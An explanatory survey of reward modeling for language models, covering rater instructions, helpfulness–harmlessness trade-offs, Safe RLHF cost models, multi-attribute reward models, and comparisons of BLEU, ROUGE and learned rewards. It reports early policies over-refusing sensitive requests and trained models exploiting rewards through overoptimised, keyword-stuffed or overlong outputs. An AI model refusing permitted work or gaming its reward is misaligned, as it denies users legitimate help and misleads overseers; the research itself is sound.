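A reward model learns helpfulness from prompts, responses and raters' choices, so in practice "helpful" means whatever raters tend to choose when asked for the more helpful response. The raters' instructions and the conversations they judge therefore matter as much as the loss function.

### What Anthropic told its raters

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues collected separate data for helpfulness and harmlessness. They mostly let raters interpret both words for themselves, and hoped that a large and varied dataset would be as useful as a smaller one checked more closely.

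For helpfulness, raters asked a 52-billion-parameter model for help with any text-only task. At each turn, they chose the more helpful and honest of two responses. The instructions compared a good assistant to a friend or an expert, and warned raters never to reward a falsehood. In one example, a user asks what a flight from Dallas to Atlanta costs. The instructions rate an exact price of $317 as terrible, because the assistant cannot look up fares. Declining to help for that reason is good, and admitting the limitation but estimating a few hundred dollars is better.

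For harmlessness, raters tried to make the assistant say offensive things or help with something like planning a bank robbery, a practice called red-teaming. They chose the more harmful of the assistant's two responses, and the other response counted as the better one in training.

Anthropic collected the data in three rounds as its models improved. The last column below gives the final reward model's ranking accuracy on held-out pairs from each round.

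| Source of the responses | Helpfulness pairs | Red-teaming pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 44,000 | 42,000 | 74% |
| Best of several samples (usually 16), picked by an early reward model | 52,000 | 2,000 | 70% |
| Models after reinforcement learning, updated about weekly | 22,000 | 0 | 67% |

Accuracy probably fell because better responses are harder to tell apart. More data of the same kind would have raised accuracy only slowly. According to a formula that Bai and colleagues fitted to the helpfulness data, doubling the number of comparisons added at most about one percentage point.

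Accuracy here means agreement with the raters, who agreed with Anthropic's own researchers on only about 63% of roughly 320 sampled pairs. The sample may have been unusually hard, since the reward model was several percentage points less accurate on it than on the full test set. The largest reward model matched the researchers' choices slightly more often than the raters did. Anthropic had selected its regular raters by spot-checking their writing rather than their choices, and early on about 20 people supplied about 80% of the data.

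### How the two goals conflicted

Bai and colleagues also trained reward models on only helpfulness or only harmlessness data and tested each on the other kind. The models scored far below chance, so they had learned something relevant but used it to prefer the wrong response. For example, if a user asks how to rob a bank, a more detailed plan does more of what the user asked but is also more harmful.

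Reward models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data did well on tests of both. To do this, a model has to distinguish reasonable requests from harmful ones, and larger models seemed better at it. Multiplying the weight of the harmlessness data by ten lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion. Mixing in comparisons of summaries didn't lower large models' accuracy on either task, so the conflict was specific to helpfulness and harmlessness.

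The size of the conflict also depends on the data. *BeaverTails* (2023) introduced a dataset in which raters judged the helpfulness and safety of the same responses separately. It found no significant correlation between a reward model's helpfulness scores and the safety labels.

During reinforcement learning, this conflict led many of Anthropic's early policies to give the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had optimized too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. A policy can easily learn to refuse outright, and refusals earn a high harmlessness score.

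The way they had collected the data made this worse. Raters picked the more harmful response at every turn, so the conversations deteriorated and contained few of the replies Bai and colleagues wanted, in which the assistant explains why a request is harmful and perhaps talks the user out of it. They partly fixed the problem by using more helpfulness prompts in training, and advised other developers to have raters choose the better response rather than the more harmful one. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, describes the model trained on both goals as significantly more harmless than the one trained only for helpfulness, though raters who judged helpfulness alone still preferred the helpfulness-only model.

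### Separate labels and a weight

When a single score is trained on mixed data, the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness is left implicit in that data. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) separated the two during annotation. Raters first marked each response as safe or unsafe, checking it against 14 categories of harm, then ranked the responses once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a full answer can rank higher for helpfulness and a refusal higher for harmlessness, so the rater does not have to decide which matters more.

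Raters agreed with each other more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately. They agreed on 69.0% of helpfulness choices and 66.5% of safety choices, compared with 61.7% when they gave one overall preference. However, the separate questions are easier partly because they leave out the hardest judgement, which is how much harm to accept for a given amount of help. The developers have to make that judgement later, when they combine the scores.

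The simplest way to combine them is a weighted average. Suppose a user asks how to fast on water for five days. A cautious answer tells the user to see a doctor and gives no details. A thorough answer explains what to expect, who should not fast and which symptoms mean the user should stop. If w is the weight on harmlessness, then:

score = (1 − w) × helpfulness + w × harmlessness

| | Cautious answer | Thorough answer |
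|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 1 | 3 |
| Harmlessness | 4 | 3 |
| Score with w = 0.5 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Score with w = 0.8 | 3.4 | 3.0 |

The thorough answer scores higher when w is below 2/3, and the cautious answer scores higher when w is above it, even though the answers and the raters' judgments stay the same. A policy trained with w = 0.8 would learn to send people to the doctor, while one trained with w = 0.5 would learn to explain.

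The weight between the helpfulness and harmlessness scores also has no natural unit. If both scores come from Bradley–Terry models, the difference between two answers' scores predicts what share of raters would choose each answer, not how useful the help is or how bad the harm would be. A reasonable weight for one kind of harm may therefore be much too low for another.

### A limit on harm

Developers can instead set a limit on harm and make the policy as helpful as possible within it. In the fasting example, both answers would meet a minimum harmlessness score of 2.5, so the policy would favor the thorough one. Only the cautious one would meet a minimum of 3.5.

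A limit needs a fixed point on the scale, which comparisons alone cannot supply because they determine only relative scores. Dai and colleagues got one from the safety labels. They trained a reward model R on the helpfulness rankings and a second model, C, which they called a cost model, on the harmlessness rankings and the labels. For a pair in which y₁ is more harmful than y₂, the cost model's loss is:

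L = −log σ(C(x, y₁) − C(x, y₂)) − log σ(s₁ C(x, y₁)) − log σ(s₂ C(x, y₂))

Here s₁ and s₂ are +1 for a response that raters marked unsafe and −1 for one they marked safe. The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The other two push the costs of unsafe responses above zero and the costs of safe responses below zero.

In reinforcement learning, the program maximises the average of R − λC, where λ is the weight on harm. It raises λ when the average cost C is above the limit and lowers λ when the average is below, so the weight changes as the policy does.

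Dai and colleagues ran three rounds of this method on Alpaca-7B, a small open model. On their own test prompts, which focused on safety, the share of responses that raters marked harmful fell from 53.1% to 2.5%, and raters also found the final model more helpful. They then used GPT-4 to compare the method with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. The extreme weights sacrificed one goal for the other, and even the moderate weights of 1 and 2 gave smaller improvements than the adjustable weight. In principle, some fixed weight should lead to much the same policy as the limit, so an adjustable weight mainly saves developers from having to find the right value by trial and error.

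The limit is a weak guarantee because it applies only to the average cost. If nine responses have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of +8, the average is −0.1 and the policy meets a limit of zero, even though one response in ten is very harmful. Dai and colleagues' method allows a tighter limit, set by adding a constant to the average. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that their method doesn't formally guarantee that the trained model meets even the average limit, and proposes a version that meets it with high probability. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), another recent method constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average.

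Developers can also handle some harm outside the reward model. Bai and colleagues built a detector for prompts that looked unlike ordinary requests for help. When given ten examples of harmful prompts, it scored a random harmful prompt higher than a random ordinary one about 94% of the time. A system could refuse prompts that score high before generating a response, but it would also refuse some unusual, harmless ones.

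### One output per attribute

Other developers divide helpfulness itself into parts. The chip company NVIDIA built the *HelpSteer* dataset (2023) after noticing that an earlier one contained helpful responses that were inaccurate, incoherent, oversimplified or too long. Its raters scored each response for overall helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

The follow-up, *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), collected scores from 0 to 4 on about 21,000 responses, with at least three raters for each. Its reward model has five outputs instead of one. Training minimises the squared difference between each output and the raters' score. Because the model predicts verbosity separately, it should be less likely to confuse length with quality.

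The five outputs can carry overlapping information. In the HelpSteer2 data, correctness correlated with helpfulness at 0.94, so one score largely predicted the other. The correlation with helpfulness was 0.50 for coherence and only 0.06 for verbosity. Wang, Dong and colleagues suggest that accuracy matters more to raters now that nearly all responses are coherent. The parts of helpfulness that separate good responses from bad ones may therefore change as models improve.

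ArmoRM, a reward model with 19 outputs, also chooses how to weight them. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, argue that safety should count heavily when a prompt could easily lead to a dangerous response, and very little when a student wants help with mathematics. A small network therefore reads the prompt and assigns each output a weight gᵢ, with the weights adding up to 1:

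R(x, y) = Σᵢ gᵢ(x) × (rᵢ(x, y) − λᵢ r_verbosity(x, y))

Most of the outputs rose with verbosity, so the formula subtracts a multiple, λᵢ, of the verbosity score from each one. Wang, Xiong and colleagues chose each λᵢ so that the corrected output no longer correlated with verbosity on a reference dataset. The weights depend only on the prompt, so a response cannot raise its score by changing them.

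ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the ordinary reward model its developers started with, although extra training data may account for part of the gain. The outputs also let developers see why a response scored well. But the network that sets the weights learned them from ordinary preference pairs, so the trade-off between qualities still depends on which responses were preferred overall. In the fasting example, ArmoRM could use a high w for this prompt and a low one for a recipe, but both values would still depend on those preferences.

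### Which qualities moved the score

When a reward model has only one output, researchers can estimate afterwards which qualities affect it. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, did this with 160,800 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and a reward model from the open-source project OpenAssistant. GPT-4 Turbo labelled every text for 19 features, including helpfulness, harmlessness, eloquence and positive tone. Revel and colleagues then fitted a linear regression:

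score = prompt constant + Σ (coefficient × feature) + error

Each feature is 1 if the text has it and 0 if not. A coefficient estimates how much higher the score is for texts with that feature when the other features are the same. To see what the Anthropic data had contributed, they ran the same regression on an earlier version of the reward model, which OpenAssistant had trained only on other datasets.

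Training on the Anthropic data raised the reward model's coefficient for harmlessness from −0.85 to 2.09 and lowered its coefficient for eloquence from 1.40 to 0.81. The later model's scores ranged from −8.5 to 6.2. The training therefore shifted the model towards harmlessness, a quality the data was meant to teach, and reduced the advantage of eloquence without removing it.

The later model still disagreed with the human choice on 26% of the pairs, even though it had trained on this dataset. On 8% of the pairs, the earlier model had agreed with the raters and the later one did not. Some of these disagreements may be the raters' errors rather than the model's. GPT-4 Turbo's labels agreed with the raters on 86% of the pairs that both versions of the model ranked as the raters had, but on only 34% of the pairs that both versions ranked the other way. GPT-4 Turbo and the reward model could share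 a bias that the raters lacked, but noisy labels are probably part of the explanation, because agreement between Anthropic's researchers and raters was low. GPT-4 Turbo also found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness between the two texts in 73% of the pairs.

Revel and colleagues then had another language model reword 1% of the pairs while keeping their meaning. The reward model's accuracy fell from 74% to 71%. The odds that it would switch to the wrong response rose by about 13% when the rewording made the preferred text less positive in tone.

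The study covers one reward model with 435 million parameters, which is very small by current standards. Some of the labels changed when Revel and colleagues used a different AI model to assign them, so the direction of the large changes is more reliable than the exact coefficients.

### What raters can and cannot judge

Every method so far assumes that raters' judgements are worth learning. Disagreement between raters is one reason to doubt this, though some of it comes from unclear instructions. In the first HelpSteer2 ratings, agreement on helpfulness was 0.47 out of a possible 1. It rose to 0.71 after NVIDIA and its contractor clarified points such as how to rate a response to an unclear prompt, dropped unreliable raters and kept only the three most similar ratings of each response. Removing responses on which raters still differed widely raised it to 0.79. In total, Wang, Dong and colleagues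 discarded about half of the ratings, so much of the final agreement came from selection.

Other disagreements reflect different priorities, and combining these by majority vote can produce inconsistent preferences. Suppose three raters compare a refusal, a warning and a full answer. The first prefers the refusal, then the warning, then the full answer. The second prefers the warning, then the full answer, then the refusal. The third prefers the full answer, then the refusal, then the warning. Two of the three prefer the refusal to the warning, two prefer the warning to the full answer, and two prefer the full answer to the refusal. Each rater is consistent, but the majority preferences are circular, so giving each response a single score can't reproduce them all. *Lecture 8* connects this problem with Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no voting rule can turn individual rankings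 into a collective one while meeting a few basic conditions of fairness.

Raters also miss errors. Anthropic's raters often preferred responses with broken web links, although their instructions warned about invented links. In the instructions' own example about the flight, the better answer put Dallas and Atlanta roughly 2,000 miles apart, but the distance is a little over 700 miles.

Reward models can favor fluent but wrong answers. Bai and colleagues tested theirs on a question about how US presidential elections work. In one response, the assistant admitted that it did not know. The other response was detailed and fluent but gave the total number of electors as 270, which is the number needed to win. The reward models strongly preferred the wrong answer.

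Bai and colleagues concluded that once errors are subtle enough, training no longer penalises them properly. They advised against relying on human feedback for honesty, or for any goal where human judgement is not the best source of information. Wang, Dong and colleagues avoided part of the problem by removing prompts that contained code, because their raters were not programmers. The remaining labels are more reliable, but the reward model learns nothing from them about judging code.

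Harm to people outside the conversation is also easy to miss. If a business owner asks for twenty fake customer reviews, a rater who takes the owner's side will call the result helpful, even though the customers who rely on the reviews have no say. Red-teaming and the safety labels in *Safe RLHF* address this by asking raters to consider harm directly, but raters can report only the harms they recognise. Anthropic's raters were also a narrow group. They worked in the United States, and none of the 28 regular raters who answered a survey was over 54.

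### Preferences and values

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences would be the wrong target even if raters were careful and well informed. The Bradley–Terry model treats a choice as a person's true utility plus random noise. But people also make systematic errors, such as being swayed by the wording of a question, and more data does not average these out.

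They also argue that people form preferences from reasons and values, which a label leaves out. Using a single score also means assuming that people can put all their values on one scale. Someone who cares about both a friend's privacy and a stranger's safety may have no fixed rate for trading one against the other. Preferences can also be cruel or unfair, and a theory about satisfying preferences gives no reason to reject those.

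Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems instead follow standards suited to their roles, such as those of a good assistant, and that everyone with a stake in a system help agree on its standards. They accept that learning a reward can work for narrow tasks where people are willing to make trade-offs among their values.

Preference data can be defended on practical grounds. Bai and colleagues relied on raters to judge helpfulness and harmlessness, without claiming to define either, because such intuitions are hard to write down as rules. Their reward model chose the better response in 86% of separate comparisons that Anthropic had written to test helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, while people averaged 75% in another group's test. The model's training data therefore carried a good deal of information about those qualities, at least as Anthropic understood them.

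Raters can also compare responses by a particular standard, regardless of which response they prefer. In *Safe RLHF*, for example, they judged which response was less harmful. This is close to what Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want, since they criticise current methods for confusing judgements about a particular standard with overall preferences. Their objection is therefore stronger against a single overall label than against comparisons in general. Separate labels still don't settle who chooses the standards or how much each one counts.

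AI companies make most of these choices, and outsiders see little of the process. *Lecture 8*, which describes the industry as of 2026, reports that companies and their data suppliers agree on detailed instructions for each rating task, which outsiders almost never see. OpenAI published its instructions for InstructGPT in 2022 but later deleted them. Its Model Spec, first published in 2024, describes how its models should behave, but Lambert notes that outsiders still cannot check whether a trained model reflects the instructions given to its raters. NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets are among the few that include both the human judgements and an account of how the company collected them.

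Bai and colleagues suggested in 2022 that an independent organisation with ethical, legal and cultural expertise could collect comparisons for everyone to use, and that a wider range of people could decide what the raters should look for.

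## Reward models, overlap and likelihood compared with human judgement

Raters' choices are an imperfect standard, but researchers can compare every kind of score against them. Two studies of summaries, from 2019 and 2020, found that learned scores matched raters' choices much better than overlap scores did. A 2025 study of chatbot responses found that BLEU, an overlap score, did nearly as well as a reward model. Most of the difference between these findings seems to come from the reference answers.

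### Ratings of news summaries

*Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* used ratings of 2,500 summaries of 500 articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. AI systems wrote four of the five summaries of each article. The fifth was the summary that the news site had published with the article, and it also served as the reference. Five crowd workers rated the overall quality of each summary on a three-point scale from −1 to 1, and the study averaged their ratings.

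The rank correlation between a summary's score and its rating was 0.26 to 0.29 for versions of ROUGE and 0.26 to 0.32 for versions of BLEU. It was only slightly higher for comparisons of whole-summary embeddings, at 0.31 and 0.33. The study also checked whether the summaries that a score ranks highly are good, which matters more for reinforcement learning. It counted a summary as good if its average rating was at least 0.5 and it was among the top two for its article. For each of these scores, more than half of the summaries it picked out as good did not meet this standard.

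The learned reward used the article and the summary but no reference summary. BERT turned both texts into embeddings, and a small network trained on pairs of rated summaries turned the embeddings into a score. On summaries held out of training, the score's rank correlation with human ratings was 0.51, and 56% of the summaries it identified as good had been rated good. The improvement depended on BERT as well as the human ratings, because the same kind of network with older text encoders reached a correlation of only 0.32 to 0.35, about the same as the best reference-based scores.

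The researchers then replaced the ROUGE reward with the learned one in an existing program that selects sentences from an article and rewrites them. Three people rated the summaries of 20 articles from 1 to 3. The average rating rose from 1.75 to 2.20, and the new version was rated higher for 75% of the articles, compared with 15% for the ROUGE version. The new version's ROUGE-1 score was lower, at 39.2 compared with 40.9. The difference in ratings was statistically significant despite the small sample, but the new version also had a cap on length. In a separate comparison of three programs that copy whole sentences, the one with the highest ROUGE scores had the lowest human rating.

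### Agreement as the summaries improved

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports a larger comparison, on summaries of Reddit posts. OpenAI trained reward models on about 65,000 human comparisons and measured how often each score favoured the summary a rater preferred. Both summaries in a pair came from the same model, so a score could not do well just by favouring the better model's summaries. The reference for ROUGE was the post author's own summary, and likelihood came from a 6.7-billion-parameter supervised model.

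| Model that wrote both summaries | ROUGE | Likelihood | Longer summary | 1.3B reward model | 6.7B reward model | Another rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, 1.3B | 57.7% | 61.9% | 54.4% | 65.8% | 70.8% | 68.6% |
| Supervised, 6.7B | 56.9% | 54.3% | 56.9% | 67.5% | 69.7% | 70.8% |
| Trained with human feedback, 6.7B | 49.9% | 47.3% | 55.8% | 57.4% | 62.3% | 60.4% |
| Supervised on news articles, 6.7B | 55.2% | 47.6% | 62.4% | 64.8% | 66.5% | 66.9% |

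On summaries from the smallest model, likelihood agreed with raters more often than ROUGE did, and both were well above chance. On summaries from the model trained with human feedback, ROUGE did no better than chance and likelihood did slightly worse, while the larger reward model agreed with raters 62% of the time. The larger reward model also nearly matched a human rater on news articles, although its training data contained only comparisons of Reddit summaries.

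Agreement was lower for the improved model partly because its summaries were harder to tell apart. Two raters agreed only about 60% of the time. If each rater sided with the majority equally often and independently of the others, a perfect score, meaning one that always picked the majority's choice, would agree with about 73% of individual choices for this model, compared with 82% for the supervised model of the same size. The larger reward model therefore covered about 61% of the distance from chance to a perfect score on the supervised summaries and 54% on the improved ones. ROUGE covered 21% on the supervised summaries and none on the improved ones. These figures are rough because rater agreement on the improved model has a standard error of about six percentage points.

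The smaller reward model did much worse on the improved summaries. Its accuracy was 57.4%, barely higher than that of a rule that always picks the longer summary. Training on human comparisons doesn't guarantee a large advantage, and network size also mattered here.

Likelihood did badly partly because each additional token lowers it. It was higher for the longer summary in only 26% to 30% of the Reddit pairs, while raters tended to prefer the longer one. Averaging per token would reduce this effect, but the comparison did not include such an average. A larger language model did not reliably help, since the likelihoods from the 1.3-billion and 6.7-billion-parameter models ranked at least 90% of the Reddit pairs in the same order.

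ROUGE probably lost its value for a different reason. Raters preferred the improved model's summaries to the human-written references about 65% of the time, even after OpenAI corrected for length. Once most responses are better than the reference, a closer match to it is no longer likely to be the better response.

Gehrmann points out that OpenAI did not test its reward model against the learned metrics that evaluation researchers already had. OpenAI's study is therefore good evidence that a learned score can beat overlap, but it doesn't show that a reward model is the best kind of learned score. Gehrmann found mixed results when comparing GPT-4o with CometKiwi, a 2022 translation metric with 550 million parameters, on one set of difficult translation pairs. CometKiwi picked the better translation more often than GPT-4o from English into Chinese (86% against 80%), but less often from Chinese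 into English (59% against 77%).

### Small edits and longer summaries

OpenAI also tested its reward models on summaries that differed in known ways. When raters made minimal edits to improve a summary, the larger reward model scored the edited version higher almost as often as people preferred it. It also nearly always scored a correct summary above one that swapped the people's roles. The smaller model scored the edited version higher 79.4% of the time and the version with the correct roles higher 92.9% of the time. Overlap scores distinguish such pairs poorly because the two versions share nearly all their words.

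ROUGE is largely insensitive to sentence order, but 75.5% of the time the larger reward model scored a post's first three sentences higher in their original order than shuffled.

The edits also showed that the larger reward model was biased towards longer summaries. When an improvement made the summary longer, the model favoured it 89.2% of the time, close to the raters' 88.6%. When an improvement made the summary shorter, the model favoured it only 66.0% of the time, compared with 76.2% for the raters. (The paper's main text gives 62.6% and 76.4% for the shorter edits.)

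The reward models made cruder errors on some artificial tests. Repeating a post's title adds nothing, yet the larger model scored the single title above the repeated one in only 58.4% of cases. OpenAI also added "What should I do?" to summaries of posts from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories rather than ask for advice. The smaller model scored the version with the irrelevant question higher about two-thirds of the time, while the larger model usually scored the original higher.

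### Picking the best of many summaries

OpenAI also tested ROUGE and three reward models with the harsher test, best-of-N, which means keeping the highest-scoring of N responses. The 1.3-billion-parameter supervised model generated up to 2,048 summaries of a post, and raters judged the summary that scored highest on each measure.

Picking the candidate with the highest ROUGE score improved the summaries at first, but quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with any of the reward models, then fell faster. ROUGE did worse even though it scored each candidate against the author's own summary, which would not be available in ordinary use. The reward models used only the post and the candidate.

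Best-of-N has two attractions as a test. It requires no training, so the result does not depend on how well a reinforcement learning run went. It also depends only on the order in which a score ranks the candidates, so it doesn't matter that ROUGE and reward models use different scales. But it is a mild form of optimisation. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the best-of-N policy and the original model is:

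KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

With N = 2,048, the divergence is only about 6.6. OpenAI's final 6.7-billion-parameter policy, trained by reinforcement learning, had a divergence of 14, and one deliberately overoptimised policy reached about 250.

At that extreme, the reward model also failed badly. For a post by a 28-year-old in San Jose who wanted to learn gymnastics, the overoptimised policy's summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". Such summaries still conveyed the gist of the post, but raters disliked them. In a series of policies trained against an earlier reward model, quality rose under light optimisation and then fell, until higher predicted quality went with lower human preference. A reward model can therefore be optimised further than ROUGE before quality falls.

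### BLEU with references from strong models

In *BLEUBERI*, Chang and colleagues tested the same kinds of score on general requests to chatbots. They used 889 pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the responses of two chatbots, and left out pairs that users had rated as ties. Because the dataset had no reference answers, they had newer AI models write them.

| Score | Ranking accuracy |
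|---|---|
| BLEU, one reference by Qwen2.5-0.5B | 60.9% |
| Always choosing the longer response | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, five references by strong models | 74.2% |
| Reward model, 8B | 76.7% |
| Reward model, 27B | 77.6% |

The paper's introduction gives 75.6% for the larger reward model, but its detailed results give 77.6%. BLEU is slightly below either figure. With 889 pairs, any of these percentages could easily shift by two or three points by chance.

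Always choosing the longer response is a better baseline than 50%. In the detailed results, BLEU with five references was about 9 points above this baseline and the reward models were about 12 points above it, so BLEU achieved roughly three-quarters of their advantage. With a single reference from either Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o, BLEU already agreed with human judgement more than 72% of the time. ROUGE-L and BERTScore did about as well as BLEU with the same Claude reference, so the result does not depend on anything specific to BLEU. Averaging BLEU with a reward model's score worked better than either alone, which suggests that their errors are partly different.

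Word overlap can favour accurate responses when a question has a definite answer and an expected format, because good responses share these details even if the rest of their wording differs. In one example, a user asked for the world's population in 2000, in Ukrainian and in English. The reference gave 6.1 billion under a heading for each language. A response that also gave 6.1 and labelled the two languages had a BLEU score of 0.18, while a response with other numbers had 0.10.

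Agreement also tended to be lower for reference writers whose references differed more in length from the responses (correlation −0.78). Gemini 2.5 Pro's references averaged 4.5 times the length of the responses, compared with 1.6 times for Claude's. Chang and colleagues suggest that a long reference contains so many unmatched word sequences that they obscure the useful differences between responses.

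BLEU's accuracy also varied by subject. On 18,219 pairs with one Claude reference each, it came closest to the reward models on writing and code but did poorly on mathematics and reasoning. Mathematical results can take many equivalent forms, and some, such as "0.5" and "one half", share no words. BLEU's rules for splitting text into tokens also handle equations badly.

### Training on BLEU

Chang and colleagues next used BLEU as a reward. They trained three models on 5,000 prompts, mostly about writing, and compared the results with training on the 8-billion-parameter reward model and with supervised fine-tuning on the same references. These are average scores out of 100 on four benchmarks, with an AI judge:

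| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| BLEU as reward | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, as many steps as reinforcement learning | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |

As a reward, BLEU nearly matched the reward model on the larger Qwen model and slightly beat it on Llama, but produced only about 60% of the reward model's gain on the smaller Qwen model. Qwen improved little or got worse when the reward was a random number, so the gains from BLEU were not just an effect of training with any reward. Supervised fine-tuning with the same number of steps did about as well as training with BLEU or the reward model. The experiment shows that good references are very useful for training, and that BLEU is one of several ways to use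 them.

The results depended heavily on the choice of prompts. Chang and colleagues picked the prompts on which the starting model had its lowest BLEU scores. In a smaller experiment with 1,000 prompts, these raised the larger Qwen model to 45.3. Randomly chosen prompts raised it to 40.7, and the prompts with the highest initial BLEU scores left it at 33.4, slightly below where it started. The reward model was less sensitive to the choice of prompts.

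In a small human evaluation, two co-authors of the paper compared 120 pairs of responses from the larger Qwen models without knowing which model had written which response. One judged the BLEU-trained model's response at least as good as that of the model trained on the reward model in 67.5% of cases, and the other did so in 52.5%. These figures include ties, so two equally good models would both score above 50%. The second annotator's figure is therefore compatible with a slight preference for the model trained on the reward model.

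The BLEU-trained model did slightly better than the one trained on the reward model on two of three tests of factual accuracy, and about equally well on the third. The tests counted claims that a web search could support, but did not measure whether the response answered the question. The small advantage may arise because a reference can supply facts that a reward model must already have learned.

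A comparison by Jiang and colleagues was less favourable to BLEU, which trailed a reward model by five to six points on two Qwen base models, as an earlier table showed. On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which had already been trained extensively to follow instructions, BLEU lowered the average from 40.9 to 39.4, while the reward model raised it to 44.3. Jiang and colleagues used randomly sampled prompts and a newer reward model, and either difference could have widened the gap.

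### References that are worse than the model

Training on overlap can do harm when the references are poor. In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) used references from ordinary sources, including Reddit answers, web documents and responses by an older OpenAI model. They trained two Qwen2.5 Instruct models with different rewards, and GPT-4 graded the trained models' responses from 1 to 5.

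| Training | 1.5B model | 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 3.21 | 3.59 |
| ROUGE-L as reward | 2.62 | 3.37 |
| BERTScore as reward | 2.47 | 3.49 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.57 | 2.59 |
| Reward model | 3.79 | 3.99 |
| PrefBERT as reward | 3.74 | 3.98 |

Every method that pushed the models to resemble the references made them worse, but the reward model, which did not use the references, improved them. Part of that improvement may not be real, because Li and colleagues found that the reward model led to long-winded responses and that AI judges tend to favour longer ones.

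PrefBERT also raised the grades, although it compares each response with the same references. Li and colleagues trained this 150-million-parameter network to predict a quality rating from a reference and a response. Some reference-based scores can therefore work even when the references are weak. A learned comparison can use a reference as information about the topic without treating every difference from it as a fault.

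### Why the studies disagree

The studies' results are consistent once we account for the quality of the references. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* used a news dataset whose references were short highlights from news websites. OpenAI examined 20 cases from the same dataset in which raters had strongly preferred the article's first three sentences to its reference. Thirteen of the references left out a key point, perhaps because the highlights' readers would already have seen the headline, and ten contained information not in the article. The Reddit references were quick summaries by the people who wrote the posts, and the best model surpassed them.

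In *BLEUBERI*, by contrast, the strongest references came from 2025 models, while the responses came from a dataset published in 2023. The models that wrote these references were much more capable than the chatbots being judged. Their developers had also trained them on judgements of quality, so each reference already contained many decisions about what to include, how to arrange it and how much detail to give. BLEU measured how closely a response followed those decisions. Its 74.2% is therefore evidence that overlap can reflect a judgement of quality that another system has already made, but not that overlap can measure quality without one.

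The results for poor references support this explanation. When the references came from a model with only half a billion parameters, BLEU was less accurate than choosing the longer response. The same pattern appears in training. Overlap rewards raised the scores of base models, which had much to learn from the references, but lowered those of the Instruct models that Li and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues used. However, a strong reference is not enough. When Chang and colleagues trained the larger Qwen model on references by Gemini 2.5 Pro alone, it scored only 34.6, almost the same as before training. Gemini's references averaged 670 tokens, and the model could write at most 512 during training. Supervised fine-tuning on the references raised the score of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to 43.1, so the model could still learn something from them that it did not learn through BLEU.

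The pairs also differed. OpenAI compared two summaries by the same model, often with only subtle differences. Chatbot Arena compares responses by different chatbots, and Chang and colleagues removed the ties, which makes the better response easier to identify. Even choosing the longer response reached 65.1% there, compared with 54% to 57% on the Reddit summaries. ROUGE's 57% and BLEU's 74% therefore come from tests of different difficulty.

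This explanation also implies a limit on overlap as a reward. A developer can use overlap to bring a weaker model closer to a stronger one, often without collecting human preferences. But overlap doesn't reward a model for improving on the reference, as happened with ROUGE on OpenAI's Reddit summaries. A developer whose model is already the best available would need either better references from people or some other source of judgement.

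The *BLEUBERI* agreement test provides little evidence about harmlessness. Some of the reference models had safety filters, and Chang and colleagues dropped every prompt for which any reference model failed to give a valid response. This removed only 11 of 900 prompts, but they were probably among the few for which refusing might have been the best response. In the training experiment, the larger Qwen model refused 2.3% of benchmark prompts after training on BLEU and 4.3% after training on the reward model, but nobody checked which refusals were justified.

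### Checking key points and style

A program might extract the decisions about quality that a good reference contains instead of matching every word. Jiang and colleagues' method, RLVRR, does this separately for content and style. For content, a language model lists the key points an answer should cover and finds short keywords for each one in the reference. The keywords make up about 15% of the reference's text. For style, the language model writes three to six small programs that check features such as length, headings and the number of paragraphs, and weights each check. The reward is the average of the content and style scores.

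The content score uses the longest common subsequence, as ROUGE-L does, but only on the keywords. If zₘ is the sequence of keywords for key point m in the reference, and yₘ is the sequence of those keywords in the response, then with M key points:

content = (1/M) × Σₘ LCS(zₘ, yₘ)/max(|zₘ|, |yₘ|)

Suppose the reference mentions "ibuprofen", "warfarin" and "bleeding" once each, in that order. A response that mentions all three but puts "warfarin" first scores 2/3 on this point. A response that repeats the whole list ten times scores 3/30, because the denominator is the length of the longer sequence. When Jiang and colleagues instead rewarded the share of keywords present, ignoring order and repetition, the model learned to write extremely long responses that included as many keywords as possible. Its average benchmark score was 17.8, compared with 31.1 for the full method.

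Matching only the reference's keywords lets the model phrase things in its own way, but it doesn't check what a response claims about them. "Ibuprofen with warfarin causes no bleeding" would get full marks on this point. The method works only if such responses are rare during training or lose marks elsewhere.

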